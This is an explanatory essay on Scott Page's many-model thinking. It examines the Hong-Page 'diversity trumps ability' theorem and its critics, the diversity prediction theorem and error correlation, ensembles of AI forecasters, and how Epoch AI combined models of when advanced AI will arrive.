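# Scott Page's many-model thinking and its use in AI forecasting and risk analysis

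## Page's case for using many models

Many-model thinking means applying several different models to one problem instead of looking for the one correct model. A model is a simplified, explicit account of how something works that people can use to draw conclusions or make predictions, such as a supply-and-demand diagram or an equation for how a disease spreads. The name comes from Scott E. Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan and the Santa Fe Institute who studies complex systems. He made the case for the approach in two books for general readers. *The Difference* (2007) is about groups of people who think in different ways, and *The Model Thinker* (2018) is about models.

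The argument begins with a weakness that all models share. A model leaves things out. That makes it simple enough to reason with, and it also makes it wrong somewhere. Page, in *Many-Model Paradigm*, an extract from the 2018 book, applies this even to Newton's laws, which hold only at certain scales. Schooling tends to hide the problem, because a textbook exercise pairs one problem with one model that happens to fit it, and the student never finds out where the model would fail. A second model with different omissions can expose the gap. Where the two disagree, at least one of them has left out something that matters. (Agreement is weaker evidence, since two models can leave out the same thing.)

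Page lists seven things people do with models: reason, explain, design, communicate, act, predict and explore. A model can be good for one of these and poor for another. A simple epidemic model may predict next month's cases badly and still explain why cases rise and then fall, or help an official design a vaccination scheme. Trusting a model's predictions too far because it explains the past well is probably a more common mistake than dismissing a model because it predicts badly.

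His Harvard Business Review article *Why “Many-Model Thinkers” Make Better Decisions* (2018) turns this into practical advice. An ensemble is a set of models or forecasters whose outputs someone combines, and its members should complement one another rather than simply be the best individual performers. Page gives three rules for building one: spread attention broadly, boost predictions, and seek conflict. For example, a hospital group might want to know how quickly its doctors will adopt an AI system for reading scans. To spread attention, it would use models that cover different factors, such as the system's accuracy, the legal liability for its mistakes and the shortage of radiologists. Boosting is a machine-learning technique in which each new model focuses on the cases that earlier models got wrong. If the hospital group's first model keeps overestimating adoption at small sites, the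 next should focus on those sites. Seeking conflict means looking for models with conflicting conclusions. A cost model might imply fewer radiologists, while a demand model implies more because doctors order more scans when scans are cheaper. Comparing the two helps the hospital group see which assumption to check first.

Two theorems support this advice, and people often confuse them. Under the diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of an average prediction equals the average squared error of the individual predictions minus their variance. The Hong-Page theorem, which is about groups that search for a solution, is the source of the slogan "diversity trumps ability" and is the one people dispute.

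### The Hong-Page theorem

*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) introduces the question with a hiring example. A firm with a hard problem tests 1,000 applicants, who all score between 60% and 90%. It must then decide whether to hire twenty of the top scorers or twenty applicants at random.

In Hong and Page's framework, each problem solver, or agent, has a perspective (a way of representing possible solutions) and a heuristic (a rule for which solutions to try next). Diversity means differences in perspectives and heuristics, not in race, gender or age, although Hong and Page think those differences may well affect how people approach problems.

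Their main evidence is a computer simulation in which 2,000 points on a circle represent possible solutions. Each point has a random value between 0 and 100, unrelated to its neighbours' values. Each agent searches for high values using three different step sizes between 1 and 12 in a fixed order, which makes 1,320 possible agents. An agent with steps 1, 4 and 11 looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with four points and eleven points. It repeats this cycle until no step leads to a higher value. An agent's ability is the average value it reaches across all 2,000 starting points.

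The agents in a team take turns. One searches until it gets stuck, the next starts from that point, and they continue until none of them can find anything better. So a team gets stuck only at points where every member would get stuck alone. Hong and Page ranked the agents, put the best ones in one team and randomly chosen ones in another, and averaged the results over 50 trials.

| Setting | Team of the best | Random team |
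|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) replicated the result in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They rebuilt the simulation with teams of nine, and the random team won on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes. But the margin is only 2 to 2.5 points out of 100 with ten agents, and less than one point with twenty. In his slides, Page (2021) still describes random teams of twenty as winning "by a substantial margin", which is generous given these figures. Diversity also had only a small difference in ability to overcome. In the one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best agent in the whole pool scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

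The random team wins because the best agents resemble one another. On any particular landscape, a few step sizes happen to work well, and the agents that have them rank highest. When a team of these agents gets stuck, no member has a new step size to try. On the first landscape that Grim and colleagues list, all nine of the best agents use step sizes 4 and 12, and together they have only five of the twelve possible step sizes. Nine random agents would have about eleven on average.

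Hong and Page then offer a theorem to explain the logic of the simulation. It rests on four assumptions about a finite pool of agents:

- From any starting point, an agent ends somewhere at least as good, and gains nothing by searching again from there.
- No agent reaches the best solution from every starting point (the problem is difficult).
- At every point short of the best solution, at least one agent in the pool moves on (the agents are diverse).
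- One agent has a higher average score than all the others.

If agents are drawn at random from this pool, with repeats allowed, then with probability one there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, such that a team of N₁ random agents outperforms the best N₁ agents from a separate draw of N.

Let m be the probability of drawing the rarest agent. At any point short of the best solution, a random agent gets stuck with probability at most 1 − m, so n random agents all get stuck there with probability at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A large enough random team therefore finds the best solution from any starting point. In the larger draw of N agents, the single best agent appears repeatedly, and once N is big enough, the top N₁ agents are all copies of it. By assumption, the best agent gets stuck somewhere short of the best solution, and its copies get stuck there too.

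### Objections and replies

Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, objects to nearly all of this in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She objects partly to Page's tone, because he had written in *The Difference* that the claim is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". She also shows that the theorem as published is false. Her counterexample has four solutions with values 1, 2, 2 and 3. Agents can move back and forth between the two tied solutions, which satisfies the assumption that some agent always moves on, but a team that starts at either of them never reaches 3.

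The repair is a one-line assumption that no two solutions have exactly the same value. In a reply that The College Fix printed with *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*, Page conceded that he and Hong had left this assumption out, and said that social scientists routinely ignore ties because random values produce them with probability zero. His explanation seems fair, and the omission is a small error.

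Thompson's other charge, that the corrected theorem is trivial, is much harder to answer. She illustrates it with a pool of six agents and a die. If you throw the die fifty times, the fifty agents you get will almost certainly include all six types. If you throw it 10,000 times and keep the fifty best, you will have fifty copies of the top agent. The theorem's assumptions already guarantee that all six types together succeed and that one agent alone sometimes fails, so the first group's advantage follows directly. No firm hires this way, and Hong and Page acknowledge in the paper that the identical top performers are an artefact of the simplified version they print. They refer to a more general version in which the top performers are merely similar.

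Álvaro Romaniega takes the same point further in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023). He removes the probability theory and shows that what remains follows from the assumptions in a few lines. He also observes that the theorem does not answer the question at the start of Hong and Page's paper, which is whether to hire twenty top scorers or twenty random applicants. The theorem compares the best applicant with a group big enough to contain everyone needed to beat that applicant, and the group will usually include the best applicant too. The assumption about copies also implies that a million Einsteins would be no better than one, which is odd when the theorem is applied to people.

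Romaniega also proves a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity", in the same style. One of his groups has less diversity, but its members never make a solution worse. The other has full diversity, but one agent makes things worse at a single point. Members can also now block one another by reversing each other's moves. The less diverse group always reaches the best solution, while the more diverse one sometimes fails to. Romaniega claims no social significance for this result, and it has none, but it shows how much the outcome depends on the assumptions. In his reply, Page comes close to agreeing. He writes that one can construct any number of conditions under which diversity beats ability or loses to it, so neither result holds as generally as 1 + 1 = 2.

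So the theorem gives Page's case very little support, and the simulation has to be judged on its own. The simulation was never really an instance of the theorem. Thompson points out that, with steps of up to 20, every agent gets stuck at the second-highest point on the circle unless the highest point lies within twenty steps ahead. With 2,000 points, the highest point is that close about one time in a hundred. Page responds that he and Hong wanted an extreme case in which the random team always wins, and expected that it would usually win in a much larger range of similar cases, for which the simulation was their evidence.

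Thompson thinks the simulation instead illustrates the well-known usefulness of randomness in algorithms. To test this, she built teams with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than a typical random team. Grim and colleagues have the stronger argument here. The measure compares step sizes position by position, so it counts an agent with steps 1, 2, 3 and an agent with steps 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they have the same three steps. When Grim and colleagues built teams to cover as many step sizes as possible, those teams clearly beat the random ones. Thompson's printed examples are consistent with this, since her ten best agents have ten of the twenty possible step sizes between them and her ten random agents have nineteen.

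The more damaging finding in the same paper is that the team of the best can win when the landscape is less random. On a purely random circle, an agent's performance on one landscape doesn't predict its performance on the next, so the "best" agents are just the luckiest. An expert should do well on new problems of the same kind, so Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscape by setting random heights only at intervals and joining them with straight lines, which gave nearby solutions similar values. Skill then carried over from one landscape to another. Steps of 1, for climbing a slope, and 12, for jumping a valley, were good almost everywhere. The team of the best began to win once the random heights were spaced more than about four points apart on average.

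The team of top performers won narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 at a spacing of six), and its advantage is easily reversed. Random teams pull ahead again when the largest available step is roughly three times the spacing or more. They also gain when all members search at once and the team moves to the best point anyone has found, although Hong and Page had reported that the procedure made no apparent difference. Top performers do better when teams are small, and teams that mix top and random agents often beat both pure kinds. To apply these results, a manager would need to know how smooth the problem is and how many approaches to it exist, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure either.

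Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, judge both of the models that Hong and Page used inadequate for weighing diversity against ability. They argue for rebuilding the models rather than just adjusting their settings. Their criticism is plausible because the worst agent in the original simulation scored nearly as well as the best, which makes the simulation a poor test of how much ability matters.

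The claim that survives is that diversity *can* trump ability. Mayo-Wilson, commenting on the debate, takes the lesson to be that it is not a conceptual truth that the best individuals make the best team, since this rule fails for some ways that groups solve problems. Most people would follow the rule in picking the fastest runners for a relay team, and assume that it holds for teams in general. Grim and colleagues also accept that diversity can trump ability, but they reject the inference that it generally does, which they found in writing on medicine, university admissions and democracy.

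### Searching and forecasting

Even the modest version of the result is about who should work on a problem, and it gives no reason to think that an average of several forecasts will be accurate. In the Hong-Page model, every agent can correctly tell which of two solutions is better, so the team keeps each improvement and discards the rest. Members who contribute nothing do no harm, and the team needs only one member to have the right idea at the right moment. Engineers testing engine designs are in roughly this position.

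Forecasters cannot check a forecast for 2035 against the answer today, so a group has no way to keep the good forecast and discard the rest. If ten people average their predictions, a very bad one shifts the result, and the single accurate one gets only a tenth of the weight. The accuracy of the average depends on how large the individual errors are and whether they cancel, and the Hong-Page theorem does not cover either. In *Making the Difference*, Page treats problem solving and prediction as separate tasks. He argues that the gain in problem solving comes from combining tools that achieve more together than separately.

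The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments on people. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) describes two tests by Krause and colleagues. The prediction that diversity can beat ability held when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but failed when the same participants worked on an abstract statistical problem. Since the marble task involves estimation, its success is poor evidence about search.

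### AI systems as members of a group

In a December 2025 Brookings article, and in work on what he calls "Generative Collective Intelligence", Page treats AI as a participant in group reasoning. This continues his work on groups, including the 2004 paper where Hong and Page argue that a problem solver's value depends on who else is working on the problem.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, University of Pennsylvania philosophers Daniel Singer and Luca Garzino Demo (2026) take the idea further by proposing teams of AI systems. They criticize developers for building, testing and ranking AI systems one at a time, as if progress would end in a single superintelligent machine. They expect deep discoveries to come from diverse groups of AI agents because such groups search more widely, can give cautious work to some members and speculative work to others, and are slower to settle on an early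 answer that merely looks promising. Medical researchers settled too early when they blamed stomach ulcers on acid and nearly abandoned the bacterial explanation. AI agents would also avoid much of the friction that makes diverse human teams hard to run.

Singer and Garzino Demo rely on Hong and Page more than they should. They write that the 2004 paper proves that diverse groups can be expected to outperform groups of experts on sufficiently difficult problems. But in the 2019 paper co-written with Grim, Singer had warned against treating the best performers in that model as experts and found that they win on many smoother landscapes. The 2026 paper reports no experiments. Its argument is strongest for work where a team can check its own progress, such as code that can be tested, because the assumption that everyone recognises an improvement is close to true there.

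It is also hard to say what counts as a different agent. Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to vary a team: add randomness to the output of a single language model, prompt copies of it to take different points of view (an economist and a political theorist, for example), or use systems with different training data and architectures. They also argue that a model criticising its own work is not a robust check, since the critic generally has the same gaps in its knowledge as the author. That objection also applies to the first two methods, because every member of the team is the same model. Such a team may try more things than one agent would, but neither method gives it facts that the model never learned.

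## When averaging different predictions reduces error

The average of several forecasts can be more accurate than any one of them, because some forecasters guess too high and others too low. The diversity prediction theorem gives the exact size of this gain for any set of numerical forecasts of one quantity. Prediction diversity is the average squared distance of the individual forecasts from their mean, and the theorem is:

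squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − prediction diversity

The proof is short. Call the forecasts x₁ to xₙ, their mean x̄ and the true value t. Each forecaster's error is the sum of two differences, one between the forecast and the mean and one between the mean and the truth:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − t)² = (xᵢ − x̄)² + 2(xᵢ − x̄)(x̄ − t) + (x̄ − t)²

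If you average this over all the forecasters, the middle term disappears, because differences from a mean add up to zero. So the average squared error equals the diversity plus the squared error of the average forecast, which is the theorem rearranged.

Page illustrates this with seven analysts who predicted the top dozen picks in the 2005 NFL (American football) draft. Their squared errors, summed over the twelve players, averaged 137.3. Subtracting the diversity of their predictions, 102.9, gives the crowd's error, 34.4. The best analyst had an error of 75 and the worst 235. Page warns that a crowd won't always beat its best member.

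The machine-learning researchers Krogh and Vedelsby derived the same identity for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), thirteen years before Page's *The Difference*. They called the diversity term "ambiguity" and allowed some networks to count for more than others. They also noticed that it can be calculated without knowing the right answer. Since the squared error of the average can't be negative, the average squared error must be at least as large as the diversity. If forecasts for 2035 are far apart, we already know that at least some of them are badly wrong. If they are close together, we know much less, because they could all be wrong by about the same amount.

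### Three forecasts of one milestone

Suppose three people forecast how many years it will take to reach some milestone, and it in fact takes 10.

| Forecasts | Average | Average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the average | Squared error of the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 13, 16 | 11 | 27 | 26 | 1 | 9 |
| 18, 20, 22 | 20 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 | 64 |
| 4, 13, 34 | 17 | 207 | 158 | 49 | 9 |

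In the first set, the errors fall on both sides of the truth and nearly cancel, so the average is more accurate than even the best forecaster. In the second set, all three forecasts are at least eight years too late. Averaging can't correct this shared bias, and the forecast of 18 is closer to the truth than the average.

The third set is the first with one forecast changed from 16 to 34. Diversity rises from 26 to 158, but the average squared error rises by more, so the squared error of the average goes from 1 to 49. The average is now seven years off, a larger error than two of the three forecasters made.

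That last result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the squared error of the average is no larger than the mean of the members' squared errors. One terrible forecast can make that mean very large, so the average can still do worse than most of the members. More diversity helps only if the accuracy of the individual forecasts stays roughly the same. Krogh and Vedelsby likewise advised making the networks disagree without raising their individual errors.

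They found this condition hard to meet in practice. To make five networks differ, they withheld a different 40 of the 200 training examples from each. Each network then had fewer examples to learn from, and the ensemble's error was about the same as when they withheld nothing. In other set-ups, withholding examples raised or lowered the error.

### Criticism of the theorem

Page writes that diversity matters just as much as individual ability, and calls this a mathematical fact. The two terms have equal weight in the equation, but both are calculated from the same forecasts, so changing one generally changes the other. A manager therefore can't tell from the equation alone whether a more diverse group will be more accurate.

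Romaniega makes this objection and adds that, because diversity can never exceed the average squared error, a large enough increase in diversity must raise the average error and the worst error the group could make. He also criticises Page's claim, made in a lecture, that a crowd goes badly wrong when its members are wrong on average and diversity is small. The forecasts of 4, 13 and 34 years are a counterexample. Their diversity is very high, but their average of 17 years is seven years too late for a milestone reached in ten.

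Page has put it correctly elsewhere, as Romaniega acknowledges. In his book *The Diversity Bonus*, Page considers how to pick three students for a forecasting group. Picking the three most accurate ignores diversity, but picking the three most diverse makes even less sense, he writes, because a very diverse group must have an average error even higher than its diversity. He recommends searching all possible groups for the one whose diversity comes closest to cancelling its average error. That is sound advice, but it amounts to choosing the group with the smallest collective error, which requires past questions with known answers.

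A broader criticism is that the theorem is a tautology. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, compare it to the Price equation in evolutionary biology, which many researchers consider empty because it follows from the definition of fitness. The comparison seems fair, since the theorem holds for any list of numbers. No observation could count against it, and it can't be used to predict whether a particular crowd will be accurate.

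Nobre and Fontanari then tested whether diversity at least tends to go with accuracy. They asked students at the University of São Paulo to guess three quantities:

- A jar held 636 candies, and the average of 105 guesses was 531, or 16.5% too low.
- A paper strip was 22.4 cm long, and the average of 139 guesses was 22.0 cm.
- A book had 784 pages, and the same 139 students guessed 561 on average, which is 28.4% too low.

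For the candies and the strip, the report gives correlations between diversity and error in random subgroups of 10, 20, 40 and 60 guesses, with 10,000 draws of each size for the jar. If more diverse subgroups were more accurate, these correlations would be negative. For the candies, they were between −0.005 and 0.07, which is close to zero. For the strip, they ranged from 0.28 in the smallest subgroups to −0.11 in the largest.

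The theorem holds exactly in every subgroup, so the paper's abstract is wrong to describe this result as a disagreement with it. The result is evidence against the inference people draw from the theorem. The test was also narrow because all the subgroups came from one pool of students, so a more diverse subgroup was probably just one that happened to include more extreme guesses. Recruiting people who use different methods could have a different effect.

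The experiment shows more clearly how a shared bias harms averages. For the candies, averaging five guesses worked best, with a 14% chance of landing within 5% of the true number. A single random guess was more likely to come that close than an average of twenty or more, because a large group's average is close to the whole crowd's mean, which was wrong. For the paper strip, which the students could judge well, larger groups always did better.

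### Error correlation

Forecasters can also be wrong together without a constant bias. Those who read the same news, for example, may all be too optimistic on one question and too pessimistic on the next. Error correlation measures how much forecasters tend to err in the same direction on the same questions.

Suppose n forecasters are unbiased, each has errors with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², divided by n², which simplifies to

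s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging five forecasters' predictions cuts the error variance by 64% if the correlation between their errors is 0.2, but by only 16% if it is 0.8. Adding forecasters reduces only the part of the variance that comes from errors they don't share. At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand forecasters would still cut the total variance by less than 20%.

When forecasters' errors are correlated, n forecasters are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between their errors. Five forecasters are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones at r = 0.2 and about 1.2 at r = 0.8. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this measure to work by Kish in 1965. It also describes experiments in which averaging one person's repeated estimates helped less than averaging different people's estimates, though the gain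 was larger if the person reconsidered from a different premise. The AI counterpart of this reconsideration is prompting copies of a single language model to take different points of view.

The formula also identifies a case where more diversity really does mean less error. Individual accuracy is fixed at s², so a lower correlation raises the expected diversity and lowers the error of the average by the same amount. (If the forecasters do share a constant bias, its square comes on top, and averaging does nothing to reduce it.)

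Professional economists' forecast errors are highly correlated. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1968 to 2023 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has had about 40 participants in recent decades. Averaging five to ten forecasts brought most of the benefit. With larger groups, the squared error levelled off near 80% of a single forecaster's for growth and 60% for inflation. In the formula, those levels correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.6. The formula fits the survey almost perfectly, but Diebold and colleagues show that this is close to a mathematical necessity, so it isn't evidence that every pair of economists is equally correlated.

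Correlation also affects which forecasters to recruit. For example, one type of forecaster might have an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between members' errors, and another a variance of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.2. The average of three forecasters of the more accurate type has a lower error variance than the average of three of the other type (0.67 against 0.70). With ten forecasters, the less accurate type does much better (0.42 against 0.55). *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, which Page wrote with P. J. Lamberson in 2012, derives the general result for mixed groups. The most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, and the type whose members' errors vary together least should dominate a large one. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* extends the analysis to biased forecasters and finds that the trade-off between diversity and accuracy is linear in large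 groups. Both results clearly improve on the claim that accuracy and diversity matter equally.

### Pooling models of human choice

*The Wisdom of Model Crowds* (He, Analytis and Bhatia, 2021) is one of the more direct tests of many-model thinking because it averaged the predictions of models, while most research on crowds averages people's judgments. It applied 58 models of how people choose between gambles, such as expected utility theory and the many versions of prospect theory, to 19 existing data sets with 825 people and 76,910 choices. Four of the models don't cover losses, so it used only 54 for gambles that could lose money. For each person, the study fitted every model to 90% of the choices and predicted the remaining 10%, repeating this until it had predicted every choice once.

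They then combined the predictions in five ways. The first was a plain average of all the models. The second averaged only the five models that had fitted best so far, and the third averaged the best ten. The fourth weighted every model by its fit, with a penalty for complexity. The fifth, the contribution crowd, weighted each model by how much worse the plain average did without it, so a mediocre model could still receive weight if it was right where the others were wrong.

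All four crowds that used past performance predicted better on average than any single model. The plain average beat most of the single models, but not all. On a score that rewards accurate probabilities, the contribution crowd beat the best single model for 72% of people with gambles where they could only win money, and for 88% with gambles where they could also lose it. The plain average beat the best single model for 22% and 65%, respectively. The comparison is demanding because He and colleagues picked the best single model with hindsight.

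The weighted crowds seem to do better because they combine models and avoid relying on one that may have fitted a small sample by luck. He and colleagues checked whether the benefit came instead from finding the right model for each person. For each person, they used only the model that had fitted that person best so far, and this did worse than using one fixed model for everybody.

The result has limits. When the score counted only whether the model had picked the right gamble, the four better crowds beat the best model for just 49% to 58% of people. The crowds' advantage disappeared in six of the 19 data sets when He and colleagues compared them with the best model for each set. The failure of the plain average also qualifies Page's advice to spread attention broadly. With dozens of models of very uneven quality, the pool beat its best member only when it drew on a record of past performance,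 which someone forecasting a one-off event doesn't have.

### Ensembles of AI forecasters

Averaging the forecasts of several language models may reduce error only a little, because the models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of systems. The correlation was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data. By the formula above, averaging three unbiased forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 cuts the variance by about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

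The paper contrasts this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in human crowds. That range is probably too low, at least for experts, since the economists in Diebold and colleagues' survey were about as correlated on growth as these AI systems.

Shared errors also weaken voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote, unlike a team in the Hong-Page model, cannot pick out a correct answer that only one model gives.

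The choice of systems for the ensemble therefore matters. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, asked how to divide five forecasts per question among five AI forecasters. Four were general systems: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The fifth was a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained further on forecasting questions. All five received background research gathered in advance. The test used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether Greenland would announce a date for an independence referendum before July. On the scale they used, a forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

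Aitchison and colleagues scored all 101 ways to divide the five forecasts among the systems, with at most three from any one system. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi. They then excluded each of these four systems in turn and found the best combination without it. Excluding Grok worsened the score by about 1.7 points, although Grok ranked only third in accuracy on its own. Excluding the specially trained model worsened it by about 0.6. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini worsened it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that the remaining systems could easily make up for the loss of either.

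This fits the theory well, but the evidence is thin. Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they choose the best team using the same 113 questions they score the teams on, which favours teams that happened to do well on those questions. They treat the ranking as robust and the exact sizes as indicative. Even the ranking needs a test on new questions, though Grok's lead over GPT-5 and Gemini is large enough to take seriously. They derive the benefit of diversity from Krogh and Vedelsby and don't cite Page, so the paper supports his general argument but doesn't apply it.

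*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, September 2026) compares human and AI crowds directly. The researchers asked 73 scholars, most of them doctoral students, and 25 language models to predict which features of an academic paper, such as its field or the estimated share of women among its authors, go with a discussion of racial or gender inequality. They scored the answers against patterns that a machine-learning analysis had found in a large set of papers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

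For racial inequality, individual people and AI systems did equally well on single features (0.411 and 0.416). Pooling raised the human score to 0.584 and the AI score to only 0.475. This is nearly the textbook case, with equal individual accuracy and a larger gain for the more diverse crowd. Across all the tasks, the human crowds were on average 86% more diverse, and the human lead on single features remained when Li and colleagues compared crowds of equal size. (Their score isn't a squared error, so the theorem applies only loosely.)

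The human advantage didn't extend to every task. Individual AI systems were far better than individual people at predicting how pairs of features combine in papers on racial inequality (0.400 against 0.128). People again gained more from pooling their predictions. The AI crowd still scored higher (0.528 against 0.348), but the difference was not statistically significant.

People and AI systems made some of the same mistakes. Many participants thought that the combination of a social science journal and a high share of female authors would make a discussion of inequality more likely, but the analysis showed the opposite. In the gender task, every person and every AI system that chose this combination got the direction of its effect wrong, so averaging their answers could not have corrected the error.

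## Combining models of when advanced AI will arrive

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect, usually given as a probability for each date. Most timelines are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, or transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To combine several timelines, forecasters choose models that rest on different evidence and convert their outputs to a common definition and scale. They then weight and pool the outputs, and examine where the models disagree. Choosing the weights is especially hard because AGI can arrive only once, and no model has a record of predicting it.

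### Inside and outside views

An inside view is a prediction based on the causal details of a case, and an outside view is a prediction based on how similar cases turned out. Someone writing a textbook can predict when they'll finish by adding up the time each chapter should take, which is an inside view, or by asking how long other textbooks took, which is an outside view. The second method probably works better, since there are plenty of textbooks to compare. AI has no close precedents, and Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about what to do in such cases.

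Hanson, an economist, recommends an outside view. He argues that new theories are easy to invent, so when we know little about something we should rely on concepts that have already proved useful on familiar problems. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replies that outside views fail when the underlying causes have changed, because everyone picks a different set of similar cases (a reference class) and gets a different answer. He prefers a "weak inside view", in which the forecaster thinks through the causal process but draws only loose conclusions, and only where the evidence is lopsided.

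In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser proposes using many outside views, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result with an inside view if you know something the reference classes leave out. For example, you might predict how much you'll enjoy a restaurant from its online reviews, a friend's opinion and your usual taste in food. If you then eat a miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, you would adjust the forecast, because none of the three sources reflects the fruit's effect.

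This deals with only part of Yudkowsky's complaint. A forecaster no longer has to rely on one reference class, but people who disagreed about the right class will probably disagree about the weights too. Inside views are also hard to turn into numbers. Muehlhauser's example of a successful inside view is the prediction that energy use would stop individual processors from getting faster around 2005, which happened in 2004. A researcher later checked the semiconductor industry's roadmaps and reported in the comments that the industry had warned of the problem well in advance. Yet the roadmaps' speed projections remained far too optimistic until the 2007 edition.

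Muehlhauser deliberately calls his method model combination rather than model averaging. A reader's comment explains the difference, drawing on a 2011 paper by Monteith and colleagues. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the one true model. As data come in, nearly all the weight moves to whichever model is least wrong, even if a mixture would predict better. Suppose AI progress depends equally on computing power and better algorithms, and each of two models covers only one of these. Averaging would eventually settle on one model. Model combination treats every possible mixture as a separate hypothesis and looks for the one that predicts best, so it could settle on an equal mix of the two. It did better than averaging in Monteith and colleagues' tests, but it needs many past outcomes to learn from, and there are none yet for AGI timelines.

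Muehlhauser points to statisticians, machine-learning researchers, the election forecaster Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, but doesn't mention Page. AI forecasters rarely cite Page. One exception is a satirical forum post about AI forecasting, which sets out Page's diversity prediction theorem to warn that a thousand experts with the same training may be worth no more than one. Combining AI timelines resembles many-model thinking, but most people who do it seem to have got the idea elsewhere.

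### Three ways to predict a date

In 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed five explicit models of AI timelines and five judgement-based forecasts by individuals or groups. The three its staff trusted most use very different evidence.

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model (2020) compares the computing power that transformative AI would need with the computing power developers will be able to afford. Nobody knows the requirement, so Cotra estimated it from several biological quantities, which she called anchors. One is the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, which could be as low as 10²⁴ operations. Another is the computation evolution needed to produce the brain, which could be as high as 10⁵². She weighted the anchors to get a probability distribution for the requirement, then projected spending on AI, the price of computing and the efficiency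 of algorithms. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the chance that developers can afford the required computing power by then. The model is an inside-view forecast, with a median date of 2052.

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors ignore most of these details. Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far. In the simplest version, Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2). If every year since 1956 counts as a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020, and the rule gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. But it also gives the first year of AI research a 50% chance of success, which is absurd. If the chance for the first year is 1 in 300 instead, the formula becomes 1/(n + 300), and the chance by 2036 falls to about 4%. The answer also depends on when the series starts and on whether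 a trial is a calendar year or a year of one researcher's work. Davidson weighted a range of such choices, and his median date was later than 2100.

Eight members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team with strong results in forecasting contests, estimated when an AI system could pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a very capable person who can consult experts. They made their estimates without a shared explicit model, and the pooled median was 2043. The team had given a significantly later date in an earlier forecast, and Epoch AI attributes much of the change to a shift from outside views to inside views.

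### Epoch AI's weights

Epoch AI put the forecasts on one scale by fitting a smooth curve to each, which gave a probability for every year. It could not reconcile their definitions, since Cotra's model is about transformative AI and Samotsvety's forecast is about a Turing test. The choice of definition can affect the result more than any later step. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

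Eight Epoch AI staff members then set the weights by judging how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right and, for the other forecasts, how well calibrated each forecaster was likely to be.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
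| All five models, pooled | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| All five judgements, pooled | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

The average weights hide wide differences between reviewers. One gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. With the same five models, the first reviewer's weights give a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and the second's give 16%.

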